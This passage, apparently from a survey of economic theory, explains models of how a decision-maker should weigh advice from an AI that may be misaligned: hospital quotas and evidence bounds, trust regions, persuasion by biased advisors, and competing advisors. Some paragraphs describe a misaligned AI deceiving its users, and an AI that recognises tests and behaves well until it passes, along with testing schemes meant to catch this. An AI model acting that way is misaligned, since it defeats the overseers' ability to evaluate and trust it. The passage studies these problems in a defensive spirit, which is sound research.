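The best value of l balances these effects. With h at 1, the hospital isolates a share (p − l)/(1 − l) of the patients. Each treated patient is worth 1 in the best case and −(1 − 2l) in the worst. Writing s for 1 − l, the hospital's weighted payoff is

(1 − (1 − p)/s) × (1 − 2λs) = 1 + 2λ(1 − p) − (1 − p)/s − 2λs.

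Only the last two terms depend on s. Their sum is smallest when (1 − p)/s² = 2λ, which gives

l = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2λ)).

For p up to 1/3, this is the best lower bound whenever λ is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). If λ is below this range, the formula gives a negative number, and the hospital should leave the attribute unrestricted. If λ is above it, the formula puts l above p, which is impossible, and the hospital should exclude the AI.

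Suppose p is 0.3 and λ is 0.5. The formula gives l = 1 − √0.7, or about 0.16. The hospital also isolates and treats about 16% of its patients, but this share equals l only because λ is 0.5. If the AI is aligned, all 16 patients treated out of every 100 need the treatment, though the hospital misses nearly 14 others who also need it. If the AI is misaligned, fewer than 3 of the 16 need it, and the payoff is about −11. The weighted payoff is 2.7 per 100 patients. With an unrestricted attribute, it could be no better than 0.

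| weight on the worst case (λ) | best lower bound | patients treated per 100 | best case | worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.35 | 0 | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 25 | 25 | −22 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 16 | 16 | −11 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| above 0.71 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hospital with a suitable attribute can therefore keep using the AI at weights between 0.5 and 0.71, where it would otherwise have to stop.

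### Fixing how many patients to treat

In the 2025 model, the hospital expects an aligned AI to recommend treating at most 40% of patients when p is 0.4, yet it oddly treats 60% if a report recommends it. In the June 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang replace the report with a quota. The hospital fixes the share of patients it will treat in each group, and the AI only chooses which patients those are. They argue that hospitals can audit such totals much more easily than individual decisions. Regulators of employment and lending already use selection and approval rates to decide which cases to review.

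The hospital is never worse off with a quota, because for any report the AI could have made, the hospital could have set the quota to the share of patients treated under that report. A misaligned AI can then choose which patients the hospital treats, but not how many. At p = 0.4, a quota of 40% limits the worst case to −2/5 instead of −3/5. The hedge point disappears, and the trade-off becomes a single line from (0, 0) to (−2/5, 2/5). For a hospital with λ = 0.4, the best available payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.08 per patient.

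With an unrestricted attribute, though, a quota can't improve the one-for-one trade-off between possible gain and possible loss, and a hospital with λ above 1/2 still does best to ignore the AI. To benefit from the AI, it also needs bounds on the evidence. With a quota, the formula for the best lower bound holds for every p below 1/2, not just up to 1/3.

In one of the paper's examples, 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment and λ is 5/8. With unrestricted evidence and a quota of 4/9, the hospital's weighted payoff is −1/9, so it would rather treat nobody. The best design has a lower bound of 1/3, an upper bound of 1 and a quota of 1/6. The payoff is then 1/6 in the best case and −1/18 in the worst, which gives a weighted payoff of 1/36.

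When most patients would benefit, the hospital instead treats people by default and uses the AI to find those it should leave out. The best lower bound is 0 and the best upper bound is √(p/(2λ)), as long as this lies between p and 1. If 70% of patients would benefit and λ is 0.5, the bounds are 0 and about 0.84, so the evidence can prove that treatment would fail but not that it would succeed.

The revised model also changes how the hospital withdraws its reliance on the AI. In the 2025 model with unrestricted evidence, it hedged in one subgroup after another but then abandoned the AI everywhere at once. When it can choose the best bounds for each group, it drops the groups one by one, starting with those whose rate of benefit is furthest from 1/2. The paper illustrates this with three age groups, for which its formulas give these cut-offs:

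| age group | share who would benefit | distance from 1/2 | stop relying on the AI when λ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 75 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 40 to 75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 18 to 39 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

This is because the lower bound can never exceed p. Among patients over 75, it can be at most 0.1, so a misaligned AI can always find people who are very unlikely to benefit. Among the youngest, it can be as high as 0.44, and wrongly chosen patients then do almost as well as patients chosen at random. The hospital needs only the base rates to rank the groups.

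The cut-off of 1/2 comes from assuming that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is twice the good, the hospital's threshold rises to 2/3. Groups well below the threshold still drop out in order of their distance from it, but the hospital has to divide that distance by 1 − p, the most that evidence could raise the probability of benefit.

### What the model leaves out

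The AI in the model is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, but many plausible systems would be neither. An AI might aim only to maximise the number of treatments, perhaps because its developer earns a fee for each one. A quota would remove that AI's motive to lie, just as a fixed number of "guilty" reports removed the prosecutor's. Fudenberg and Liang suggest studying an AI whose goal mixes the hospital's payoff with something else. The 2025 model can't easily accommodate such an AI, because the argument that two-valued attributes are enough fails once there is a third, partly aligned type. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) suggests that the results for such an AI could be more favourable to delegation.

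According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a decision-maker can rationally hand an AI every kind of problem only if their values are almost perfectly aligned, but can rationally hand it particular kinds even if their values are moderately misaligned.

The hospital also makes only one decision in the model. In practice, it could watch how the treated patients fared and learn whether the AI was aligned. Fudenberg and Liang point out that this would give the hospital a reason to delegate early, at the risk of early harm. A misaligned AI that expected such monitoring might behave well at first.

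The assumptions about the attribute are also extreme, since the best case pairs an aligned AI with the most helpful attribute possible and the worst case pairs a misaligned AI with the most harmful one. Suppose instead that p is 0.3 and the attribute isolates 30% of patients but is unrelated to need. An aligned AI would then get nobody treated, for a payoff of 0. Out of every 100 patients, a misaligned AI could still get 30 treated, but 9 of them would need it, so the payoff would be −12 instead of −30. Reading λ as the probability of misalignment therefore overstates both the hospital's potential gain and its potential loss.

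The bounds may be the hardest part to put into practice. The model assumes that the hospital doesn't know how an attribute is related to need, but does know that no value of it could push the probability of need below, say, 0.16. In the model, the hospital can set the bounds freely by choosing among many attributes, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive them from data. The hospital must also know the base rate, so it can't use the check for advice on a question that has no base rate.

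## How far to trust advice that may be adversarial

A doctor who asks an AI about a single patient can't compare its recommendations with a known base rate, as a hospital with hundreds of patients can. But she may have some idea of how likely the AI is to be honest, and she has evidence of her own. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how a decision-maker in her position should use the AI's answer to get the best possible guarantee against harm.

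In their model, the advisor has some information about the state and forms a belief. With probability α, the alignment probability, it reports this belief truthfully. Otherwise it can report anything. The decision-maker combines the report with her private information and acts. She knows the prior, α, and how often an honest advisor would hold each belief, but she doesn't know what a misaligned advisor would do. She therefore chooses a rule for responding to reports that maximises

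α × (average payoff if the reports are true) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any false reports could cause).

The decision-maker plans for the worst because she can't rule out any output from a misaligned AI. Dworczak and Smolin stress that she need not think the AI wants to hurt her.

### The trust region

The decision-maker's rule assigns a response to each report, and these responses form a menu. A hostile advisor can trigger any response on the menu, so the harm it can do depends only on what the menu contains, not on which report leads to which response. The decision-maker can therefore match responses to reports as if the advisor were honest, choosing for each report the response on the menu that would be best if the report were true.

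Every response on the decision-maker's menu should be the best one at some belief, because otherwise another response would be better for her in every state. The beliefs that correspond to the menu make up the trust region. She acts on the advisor's reported belief if it is inside the region, and on the closest belief inside the region if it isn't. A larger region lets her gain more from an honest advisor but exposes her to more harm from a dishonest one.

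"Closest" here refers to cost. Let U(μ) be her best expected payoff when the advisor's information puts her at belief μ, before she sees her own. The Bregman distance from μ to another belief μ′ is

D(μ, μ′) = U(μ) − [U(μ′) + ∇U(μ′) · (μ − μ′)].

The term in square brackets is the height at μ of the tangent to U at μ′. It equals her expected payoff from acting on μ′ when the correct belief is μ, so the distance is the expected payoff she loses by acting on the wrong belief. For example, suppose the state ω is 0 or 1, and she chooses a number a and loses (a − ω)². The distance is then (μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the probabilities of state 1.

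With two states, the trust region is an interval around the prior, and she replaces any report outside it with the nearest endpoint. Suppose the prior is 0.5, she has the squared loss just described, and an honest advisor's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If α is at least 0.5, the region extends (1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / (2α) on either side of 0.5, according to Dworczak and Smolin's formula.

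| alignment probability α | trust region | belief she acts on after a report of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 only | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.95 |

Even an advisor that is honest 99% of the time (α = 0.99) can't persuade the decision-maker to act on a probability of 0.95. An honest advisor seldom holds very extreme beliefs, but a hostile one would report them as often as it could. If she trusted every report, she would get an honest report above 0.99 about once in 100 cases. A hostile advisor could send one whenever its own belief was below 0.5, adding a false report about once in 200 cases. About a third of the reports above 0.99 would then be false.

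The doctor discounts the AI's report but gives her own evidence full weight. Suppose α is 0.8, the AI reports 0.95, and her own examination, which is right 75% of the time in either state, also points to state 1. She first lowers the 0.95 to 0.67, then applies Bayes' rule to her examination result, which raises her probability of state 1 to 0.86. If she had taken the report as given, that probability would be 0.98.

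The region can be asymmetric. Dworczak and Smolin prove that it shifts towards beliefs at which new information changes the decision less. If errors in state 1 cause larger losses than errors in state 0, she already chooses numbers close to 1 for most beliefs, so a false report of a high probability does little harm, and the region moves up. In the example with α = 0.8, tripling the loss from errors in state 1 moves the region only from 0.326–0.674 to about 0.328–0.677, and no multiplier moves either end by as much as 0.01.

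Dworczak and Smolin show that with more than two states, the region can always be a single connected piece, but it may have dents. Filling a dent would add beliefs that a hostile advisor could exploit.

For example, a hospital with a radiology model that reports the probability of cancer would use moderate probabilities as reported and cap those close to 0 or 1. It would need other evidence, such as a follow-up test or a second reader, to be nearly certain.

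### The hostile advisor's persuasion problem

The decision-maker chooses her rule without knowing how a misaligned advisor will behave. Dworczak and Smolin prove that this ignorance does not lower the payoff she can guarantee herself, at least when there are finitely many reports and finitely many kinds of private information. She can guarantee the same payoff as if she saw the hostile advisor's strategy before responding.

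The problem can therefore be solved as the hostile advisor's persuasion problem, with an added constraint. The hostile advisor chooses a set of posteriors for the decision-maker that averages to the prior, to make her expected payoff as low as possible. In every state, however, the signal must be truthful with probability at least α, because an aligned advisor sends that share of the reports. The most the hostile advisor can do is therefore dilute the true reports with false ones. Without this constraint, the hostile advisor would reveal nothing, like the prosecutor who wanted wrong verdicts.

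This also explains why the decision-maker should take moderate reports at face value. A hostile advisor does the most harm with reports at or beyond the edge of the trust region, so reports strictly inside it come only from an honest advisor. Reports outside it may be true or false. In equilibrium, the hostile advisor spreads its false reports so that Bayes' rule gives the decision-maker exactly the boundary belief prescribed by the trust-region rule. With two states, the ends of the region are therefore the posterior bounds l and h.

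So she doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. After each report, the action it prescribes is also the best one for a Bayesian who expects this hostile strategy.

Suppose two states are equally likely and the advisor always knows which one holds. An aligned advisor names the true state, and a misaligned one names the wrong state. If the probability α that the advisor is aligned is 0.6, the decision-maker's posterior for state 1 is 0.6 after a report of "state 1" and 0.4 after a report of "state 2". At α = 0.5, both posteriors are 0.5, so the reports carry no information.

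When α is below 0.5, the hostile advisor does better by sometimes telling the truth than by always lying. If it always lied at α = 0.3, reports would be wrong 70% of the time, and the decision-maker could benefit by doing the opposite of what they recommend. To prevent this, the hostile advisor should lie about 71% of the time, so that reports are right exactly half the time overall. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies a similar idea of reversing advice when training an AI system on several experts' judgments about which of two behaviours is better. The method learns a trust value for each expert and reverses the judgments of an expert whose value is negative.

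### Minimal viable alignment

A hostile advisor finds it harder to hide the truth when there are more states. Suppose three suspects are equally likely to be guilty and the advisor knows which one is. An aligned advisor names the guilty suspect, while a misaligned one names one of the two innocent suspects at random. If the probability α that the advisor is aligned is 0.5, the suspect it names is guilty with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The reports become uninformative only when α falls to 1/3, because each suspect is then equally likely to be named whoever is guilty.

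No other strategy can make the reports uninformative when α is above 1/3. For the reports to carry no information, each name must come up with the same probability whoever is guilty. The name "A" comes up with probability at least α when A is guilty, so it would need at least that probability when B or C is guilty too. The same holds for "B" and "C", but three probabilities above 1/3 add up to more than 1. With N states, the same argument gives a limit of 1/N.

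Dworczak and Smolin define minimal viable alignment as the highest α at which a hostile advisor can make every report uninformative. They prove that:

1. With N states, it lies between 1/N and 1/2 for any advisor that has some information, and every value in that range is possible.
2. If α is above it, the decision-maker strictly gains from the advisor in every problem where any change in belief is useful to her. If α is at or below it, no decision-maker gains.

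The upper limit holds because the hostile advisor has only the same information as the honest one. Honest reports make some messages more common in one state than in another. To hide this, the hostile advisor must send false reports that create equal differences in the opposite direction. Relabelling messages or adding noise can't make the original differences larger, so if honest reports outnumber false ones, some information always gets through.

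An advisor's threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what it knows. If it has K possible beliefs and none of them is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights, the threshold is 1/K. An advisor that knows only whether A is guilty has two possible beliefs, so its threshold is 1/2 even though there are three suspects.

Having more possible beliefs doesn't always help. Suppose the advisor finds a clue that points either to or away from one of the three suspects, with all six possibilities equally likely. A clue that points to A makes A's probability 1/2 and the others' 1/4 each, and one that points away from A makes A's 1/6 and the others' 5/12 each. Each of the six beliefs has an opposite that averages with it to the prior. A hostile advisor can report the opposite of every clue, so the reports are uninformative at α = 1/2. A hostile advisor who knew the culprit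 couldn't do this, because "A is guilty" had no single opposite.

The decision-maker also needs enough actions to benefit from a low threshold. Suppose she must name the culprit from three suspects and gets 1 if she is right. Repeating the advisor's answer guarantees her a payoff of α, compared with 1/3 for guessing. At α = 0.4 the advice is worth following, but the gain is only about 0.07. With ten equally likely suspects, an advisor that was honest only 20% of the time would double her chance of being right. If she had only two actions, such as arresting A or letting A go, she would need an α above 1/2 however many suspects there were.

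### All or nothing with two actions

Dworczak and Smolin have a formula for a decision-maker who has two actions and no private information. Consider a doctor who can treat a patient or not. For each belief an honest advisor might report, calculate her expected payoff from treating, taking the payoff from not treating as 0. The *gain* is the average of the positive payoffs, with negative ones counted as 0. The *loss* is the average size of the negative ones, with positive ones counted as 0. She should trust every report if

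α > max(gain, loss) / (gain + loss),

and ignore every report if α is below this threshold. Except in special cases, no partial trust does as well.

Suppose 30% of patients need the treatment and the advisor knows which ones. The doctor gains 1 from treating someone who needs it, loses 1 from treating someone who doesn't, and gets 0 from not treating. If the doctor follows the advice, an honest advisor gets exactly the right patients treated, for an average payoff of 0.3, and a hostile one gets exactly the wrong ones treated, for −0.7. If the advisor is honest with probability α, following the advice gives 0.3α − 0.7(1 − α), or α − 0.7, which is better than treating nobody only if α is above 0.7.

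She can't improve on this by following the advice half the time, since that would halve both the benefit and the harm. If she had many possible actions, she could respond more mildly to an extreme report, but here she can only treat or not treat.

The threshold for α is lowest, at 1/2, when the expected gain and the expected loss are equal. It can be very high for rare conditions. If only 1% of patients need the treatment, and treating someone who needs it does as much good as a wrong treatment does harm, α must exceed 0.99. If it does 99 times as much good, any α above 0.5 is enough.

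A less accurate advisor needs a higher α. In the next table, 30% of patients again need treatment, and the advisor's test is equally accurate for patients who need treatment and those who don't.

| accuracy of the advisor's test | gain | loss | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.4 | no α is enough |

In every row, the gain minus the loss is −0.4, the payoff from treating everyone. This follows from Bayes plausibility, because beliefs average to 0.3 however accurate the test is. A less accurate test therefore lowers the gain and the loss by the same amount, and the gain reaches zero first because it is smaller.

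### What enforcing the base rate adds

The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model faced the same payoffs and the same 30% rate of need, but could put the AI to use as long as the weight λ on the worst case was below 1/2. If we read λ as the probability of misalignment, this means α above 0.5 instead of 0.7. The difference comes from how many patients a hostile advisor can get treated. If the hospital fixes the number of treatments at the known rate, the payoffs per 100 patients are:

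| | advisor is aligned | advisor is misaligned | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| advisor can recommend any number of treatments | 30 | −70 | 0.7 |
| advisor must recommend exactly 30 treatments | 30 | −30 | 0.5 |

An honest advisor would recommend 30 treatments anyway, so the rule does not restrict it. The rule helps more when fewer patients need treatment. At a base rate of 10%, it lowers the required α from 0.9 to 0.5.

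In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hospital doesn't know how useful the patients' attributes will be, whereas in Dworczak and Smolin's, the decision-maker knows how informed the advisor is and is uncertain only about how it behaves when misaligned. The values 0.5 and 0.7 are therefore most comparable when the advisor knows exactly who needs treatment.

The models also differ on what information to share with the AI. The hospital chooses which attributes to show it, since the AI may find patterns the hospital can't see. Dworczak and Smolin's decision-maker can interpret her own evidence, so she should keep it private and combine it with the report herself.

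Even without a quota, a doctor who uses the same AI for hundreds of patients can notice that it recommends treatment for 70 in 100 when only 30 should need it. The higher threshold of 0.7 applies to decisions where she can't check this.

### How much the assumptions matter

The decision-maker has to know how good an honest advisor's information is. Suppose she thinks the AI's test is always right when it is right only 80% of the time. At α = 0.75, she follows the advice and expects to gain 5 per 100 patients, but her guarantee is really a loss of 5. The model also assumes that a misaligned AI knows no more than an aligned one. If the aligned AI had the 80% accurate test but the misaligned one knew exactly who needed treatment, the required α would rise from 0.83 to about 0.88.

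If she plans for the worst case, she may also reject advice that would help. The next table still assumes a 30% rate of need and a fully informed advisor, but now she knows what a misaligned advisor would do. It shows when following the advice is better than treating nobody.

| what a misaligned advisor does | payoff per 100 patients if misaligned | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| always recommends the wrong action | −70 | 0.70 |
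| always recommends treatment | −40 | 0.57 |
| tosses a coin | −20 | 0.40 |
| never recommends treatment | 0 | 0 |

An AI that always recommended treatment would behave like the prosecutor who reported "guilty" whenever he interfered with his test. The judge could rely on that prosecutor once his credibility reached 4/7, or about 0.57, as in the table. A doctor who was confident that this was the only likely form of misalignment would give up useful advice by requiring a credibility of 0.7. But if she used the lower threshold and was wrong about the form of misalignment, she would lose the guarantee that 0.7 provides.

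The hardest assumption to satisfy is probably that she knows α. A lower bound is enough, because any rule she adopts does at least as well with an honest advisor as with a hostile one. If she knows only that α is at least 0.6, she gets the best guarantee by acting as if it were 0.6. But a reliable lower bound may be almost as hard to find as the exact value, especially for a new system with no record.

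Over repeated decisions, the decision-maker might learn how far to trust the advisor. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that observes an expert's outcomes. If the expert makes only occasional mistakes, the learner still reaches the truth, but more slowly. An expert that deliberately mixes misleading outcomes with genuine ones can steer the learner's beliefs in a harmful direction, so the paper proposes a learner that accounts for its trust in the expert as it learns.

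Testing an AI before using it reveals little if a misaligned one can recognise a test and behave well until it has passed. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose making the tests indistinguishable from the real task and erasing the AI's memory between them. A misaligned AI must then risk either failing the tests or behaving well in real use. Suppose it gains 1 from behaving badly in real use, loses 1 from behaving well, and gets 0 if nobody uses it. It would rather go unused than behave well more than half the time, so it would pass three tests at most one time in eight. If an aligned AI always passes, passing all three raises α from 0.6 to at least 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker who commits in advance to how she will use the results can, with enough tests, screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly, even if the AI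 gets noisy clues about whether it is in a test.

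## How much the decision-maker gains from a biased advisor

With the prosecutor's best test, the judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as with no evidence, so she gains nothing from it. The prosecutor gains 60 convictions. Full disclosure would make the judge right about all 100.

She can't lose from the test on average either, because she could always ignore it. Her best expected payoff at belief μ is the larger of μ and 1 − μ. This function is convex and her posteriors average to the prior, so her average payoff with the test is at least her payoff at the prior. The argument requires her to know the test's error rates, so it doesn't apply to a hospital that acts on probabilities claimed by an AI.

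Advice has value to the decision-maker only if some message makes her strictly prefer an action other than her default. The prosecutor's test has no value to the judge, because its evidence of guilt only makes the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

### Many guesses from one report

A decision-maker can gain something even from a biased advisor when a single report bears on many questions, as it often does. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) gives an upper bound on that gain. In its model, an AI sees a string of n bits, and a human knows only the prior probability of each string. She guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point each time she guesses 1, right or wrong. It commits to a rule for what to signal about each string, and she knows the rule. With one bit and a prior probability of 0.3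 that it is 1, the model is the same as the prosecutor and judge example.

Let R₀ be the human's expected score without advice and R her expected score under a signal that is best for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

The AI's advice can therefore close at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Since she can expect to get at least half the bits right without help, R is also at most 3/2 times R₀.

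For the proof, let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1, and let P be the sum of these probabilities. Let M be the sum of min(1, 2pᵢ) over all bits, which is the number of 1s the AI could expect if it could persuade her about each bit separately. Let S be the number it actually expects.

1. For any bit, count one point if the guess is right and another if the guess is 1. The total is at most 1 if the bit is 0, and at most 2 if the bit is 1. Adding over all bits gives R + S ≤ n + P, so the more guesses of 1 the AI obtains, the lower the ceiling on the human's score.
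2. The AI can always make S at least (M + P)/2. It draws a second string from the prior and shows her both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. For bit i this happens with probability 2pᵢ − pᵢ², which is never less than half of min(1, 2pᵢ) + pᵢ.
3. The AI's best signal does at least as well as this one, so R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2. Her score without advice is R₀ = n + P − M, and substituting it gives (n + R₀)/2.

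If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one as a separate courtroom case and reach S = M. Step 1 then gives R ≤ R₀, so the human gains nothing. If the bits are only slightly dependent, she can gain only a little. Suppose every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Then she gains at most ηn correct guesses, or 5 for 100 bits and η = 0.05.

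The decision-maker can gain from a biased AI advisor when her yes-or-no questions are linked in a way that stops the AI from persuading her about each one separately. Suppose exactly one of four equally likely suspects, A, B, C and D, is guilty. She answers seven questions: one for each suspect, on whether that suspect is guilty, and three on whether the guilty suspect is in the pair A and B, A and C, or A and D. The AI's goal is to get as many yeses as possible. If it says nothing, it gets at most 3, and she expects to get 4.5 answers right. It does best by naming the guilty suspect and an innocent one in random order, which gets it 4.5 yeses on average. To make those two suspects plausible, it has to clear the other two, which raises the number of answers she expects to get right from 4.5 to 5.

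The largest gain that Yachbes and Tardos show involves six bits and six possible strings. Five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sixth is 1 with probability 0.4, so without advice the human expects 3.1 correct guesses. One of the signals that are best for the AI raises this to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. This example depends heavily on ties. The signal gets the AI five guesses of 1 on average, but silence would also get it five if she guessed 1 for each evenly balanced bit. She reaches 3.9 only if the AI picks the signal that is best for her from those that are equally good for it.

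The highest possible ratio is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5, but Yachbes and Tardos do not determine its exact value. These numbers are upper limits on the benefit, even though the paper's title uses the word "guarantees". In the courtroom case, the upper limit is 85% correct verdicts, and the judge gets 70%. The model guarantees only that she does as well as she would have without advice.

### Two advisors with opposite aims

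If the judge also hears from a defence lawyer who wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions, and each can add any further test to the evidence, then in equilibrium she learns the truth about every defendant. If the evidence left her at 0.5, the defence lawyer would add a test that moved her to either 0.49 or 1, and she would then acquit 98% of the time. If it left her at 0.3, the prosecutor would add his usual test. One of them gains by adding a test whenever she is uncertain, but once either side has disclosed everything, no further test can change her belief.

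*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition between advisors can increase or reduce the information revealed. To ensure that competition doesn't reduce it, each advisor must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on its own, whatever the others do. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) gives this condition's usual name, "Blackwell-connected".

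If the condition holds, competing advisors never reveal strictly less than they would by colluding to maximise their total payoff. If collusion revealed more, at least one advisor would prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about alone, so the competitive outcome wouldn't be an equilibrium. This result holds whatever the advisors want. But competition and collusion may reveal different things, with neither more informative than the other, in which case some decision-makers would prefer collusion.

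The condition fails when advisors need each other's information. Suppose two companies each hold half of a data set, neither half is informative alone, and both companies would profit from publishing the whole. If both stay silent, neither gains by publishing its half, so silence is an equilibrium, even though they would publish everything if they colluded.

Advisors may also compete to be the one the decision-maker chooses. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), each advisor promotes its own proposal and discloses more as rivals enter, approaching full disclosure as the number of rivals grows without limit. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), two advisors are enough for full disclosure, provided each thinks its rival might share the decision-maker's interests completely.

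In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*) compared a single advisor with two who revealed information publicly, one after the other. In line with the theory, two advisors revealed more in total and the decision-maker earned more, but the advisors stopped short of the full disclosure that the theory predicts.

### Advisors whose biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a person who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. They ask when competition between the AIs would serve her as well as a single, perfectly aligned AI would.

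Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to her own. Let u(a, ω) be her payoff from action a in state ω, and Uᵢ(a, ω) that of AI number i, all between 0 and 1. There must be nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε for every action and state.

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the AIs' payoffs. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's payoff is higher when patients recover and when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If every drug has one sponsor and all the biases are equally strong, the biases cancel in the average of the AIs' payoffs, which equals the doctor's payoff plus a constant. The biases don't cancel if one of the drugs has no AI promoting it.

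The AIs commit to rules for conversation, and the user sees these rules, talks to all the AIs and then acts. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned AI could tell her which action is best, her expected payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get from that AI. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching to the aligned AI's rule. If one did switch, she would learn her best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same no matter which AI switched. The weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is therefore no higher under aligned advice than in equilibrium. Since that average is within ε of her own payoff, apart from the constant, she could get at most 2ε more from aligned advice than in equilibrium.

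A variant drops the assumption that an aligned AI could identify the best action. The user evaluates all the AIs, then talks only to the one that serves her best. The bound is the same, because any AI could offer the aligned rule and be chosen.

Having several advisors isn't enough to help the decision-maker, as a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues shows. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer gets 2 if the judge correctly reaches the verdict that lawyer wants, 1 if she reaches it wrongly, and 0 otherwise. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, which is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer's test clears all the innocent and half the guilty. The judge is then right two times in three, no better than if she had convicted everyone without evidence.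 She learns the truth only if the lawyers take account of each other.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The earlier pair of lawyers cared only about the verdict, so no weighted average of their utilities depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the theorem gives the judge no guarantee, but competition between the lawyers still reveals the truth.

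### How often the condition might hold

One argument for the condition is that developers try to match the user's goals but err in different directions, so their errors average out. Collina and colleagues prove that this works if the errors are independent and average to zero, but it may take many AIs. With ten states and ten actions, by their formula, it takes about 415 AIs to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability, and the user could still lose 0.2. Systems trained on similar data would probably share many of their errors.

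They also tested how close a weighted average comes in practice by prompting language models to play AIs with different values. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

| data | whose judgments stood for the user's | AI advisors | reduction in squared error compared with the best single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moral scenarios (ETHICS) | GPT-4.1-mini with a plain prompt | 100 rewordings of that prompt | about 52% |
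| film ratings (MovieLens) | average ratings from human viewers | 100 rewordings of a prompt to rate films | about 71% |

In a third test, they compared the survey answers of individual Americans with those of nine language models. They sampled 50 people for each of four groups of questions. Weighted combinations of the models again matched people's answers better than the best single model did.

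These results support the claim that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's condition, which requires a close match at every action and state, while squared error measures only the average match. The unweighted average also did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single AI. That counts against the idea that errors are independent and cancel out. But the user doesn't need to know the right weights, because the theorem requires only that they exist.

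Collina and colleagues then computed equilibria of the variant in which the user picks one AI, using three small payoff tables and up to six AIs. The user's lowest equilibrium payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, as the proof guarantees. It was usually higher but sometimes equalled the bound. In most cases, adding just a second AI helped her considerably.

### Whether advisors would find the equilibrium

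All these guarantees assume that the advisors reach an equilibrium, which may be too hard to compute. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, study advisors who send their messages independently of one another. A single advisor can find its best signal with a linear program. With a rival, it must choose one signal for all the beliefs the decision-maker might hold after seeing the rival's message. Hossain and colleagues prove that finding this best response, or even approximating it very closely, is NP-hard with just two advisors.

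Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, a problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This holds even with two advisors, two states and four actions, if the decision-maker is sometimes indifferent between actions after learning the state and breaks ties in certain ways.

Full disclosure by every advisor is an easy equilibrium to find when the decision-maker has a single best action in each state, but the advisors may dislike it. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to search 1,250 randomly generated problems for other sets of signals in which no advisor could gain by slightly changing its own signal. These typically left every advisor better off than full disclosure did. Real advisors who adjust their signals step by step might settle on something similar, which would leave the decision-maker worse off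 than full disclosure.

### Rules the decision-maker sets for herself

A decision-maker with only one advisor can still get better information by restricting her own responses in advance. Suppose the judge could bind herself to convict only at some threshold above 0.5. The prosecutor would then aim for that threshold instead:

| threshold the judge commits to | convictions per 100 defendants | correct verdicts per 100 |
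|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 97 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 |

The rule has to bind her. If she committed to 0.75 and the prosecutor brought her belief to 0.6, she would be tempted to convict. If he expected her to give in, he would go back to his original test. A legal standard of proof could prevent this.

A threshold can also be too strict. If no evidence has a likelihood ratio above 5 or below 1/5, her belief in guilt can't exceed 0.68. If she committed to a threshold at that upper bound, she would be right 83% of the time. If she set it at 0.7, she would never convict, and her accuracy would fall back to 70%.

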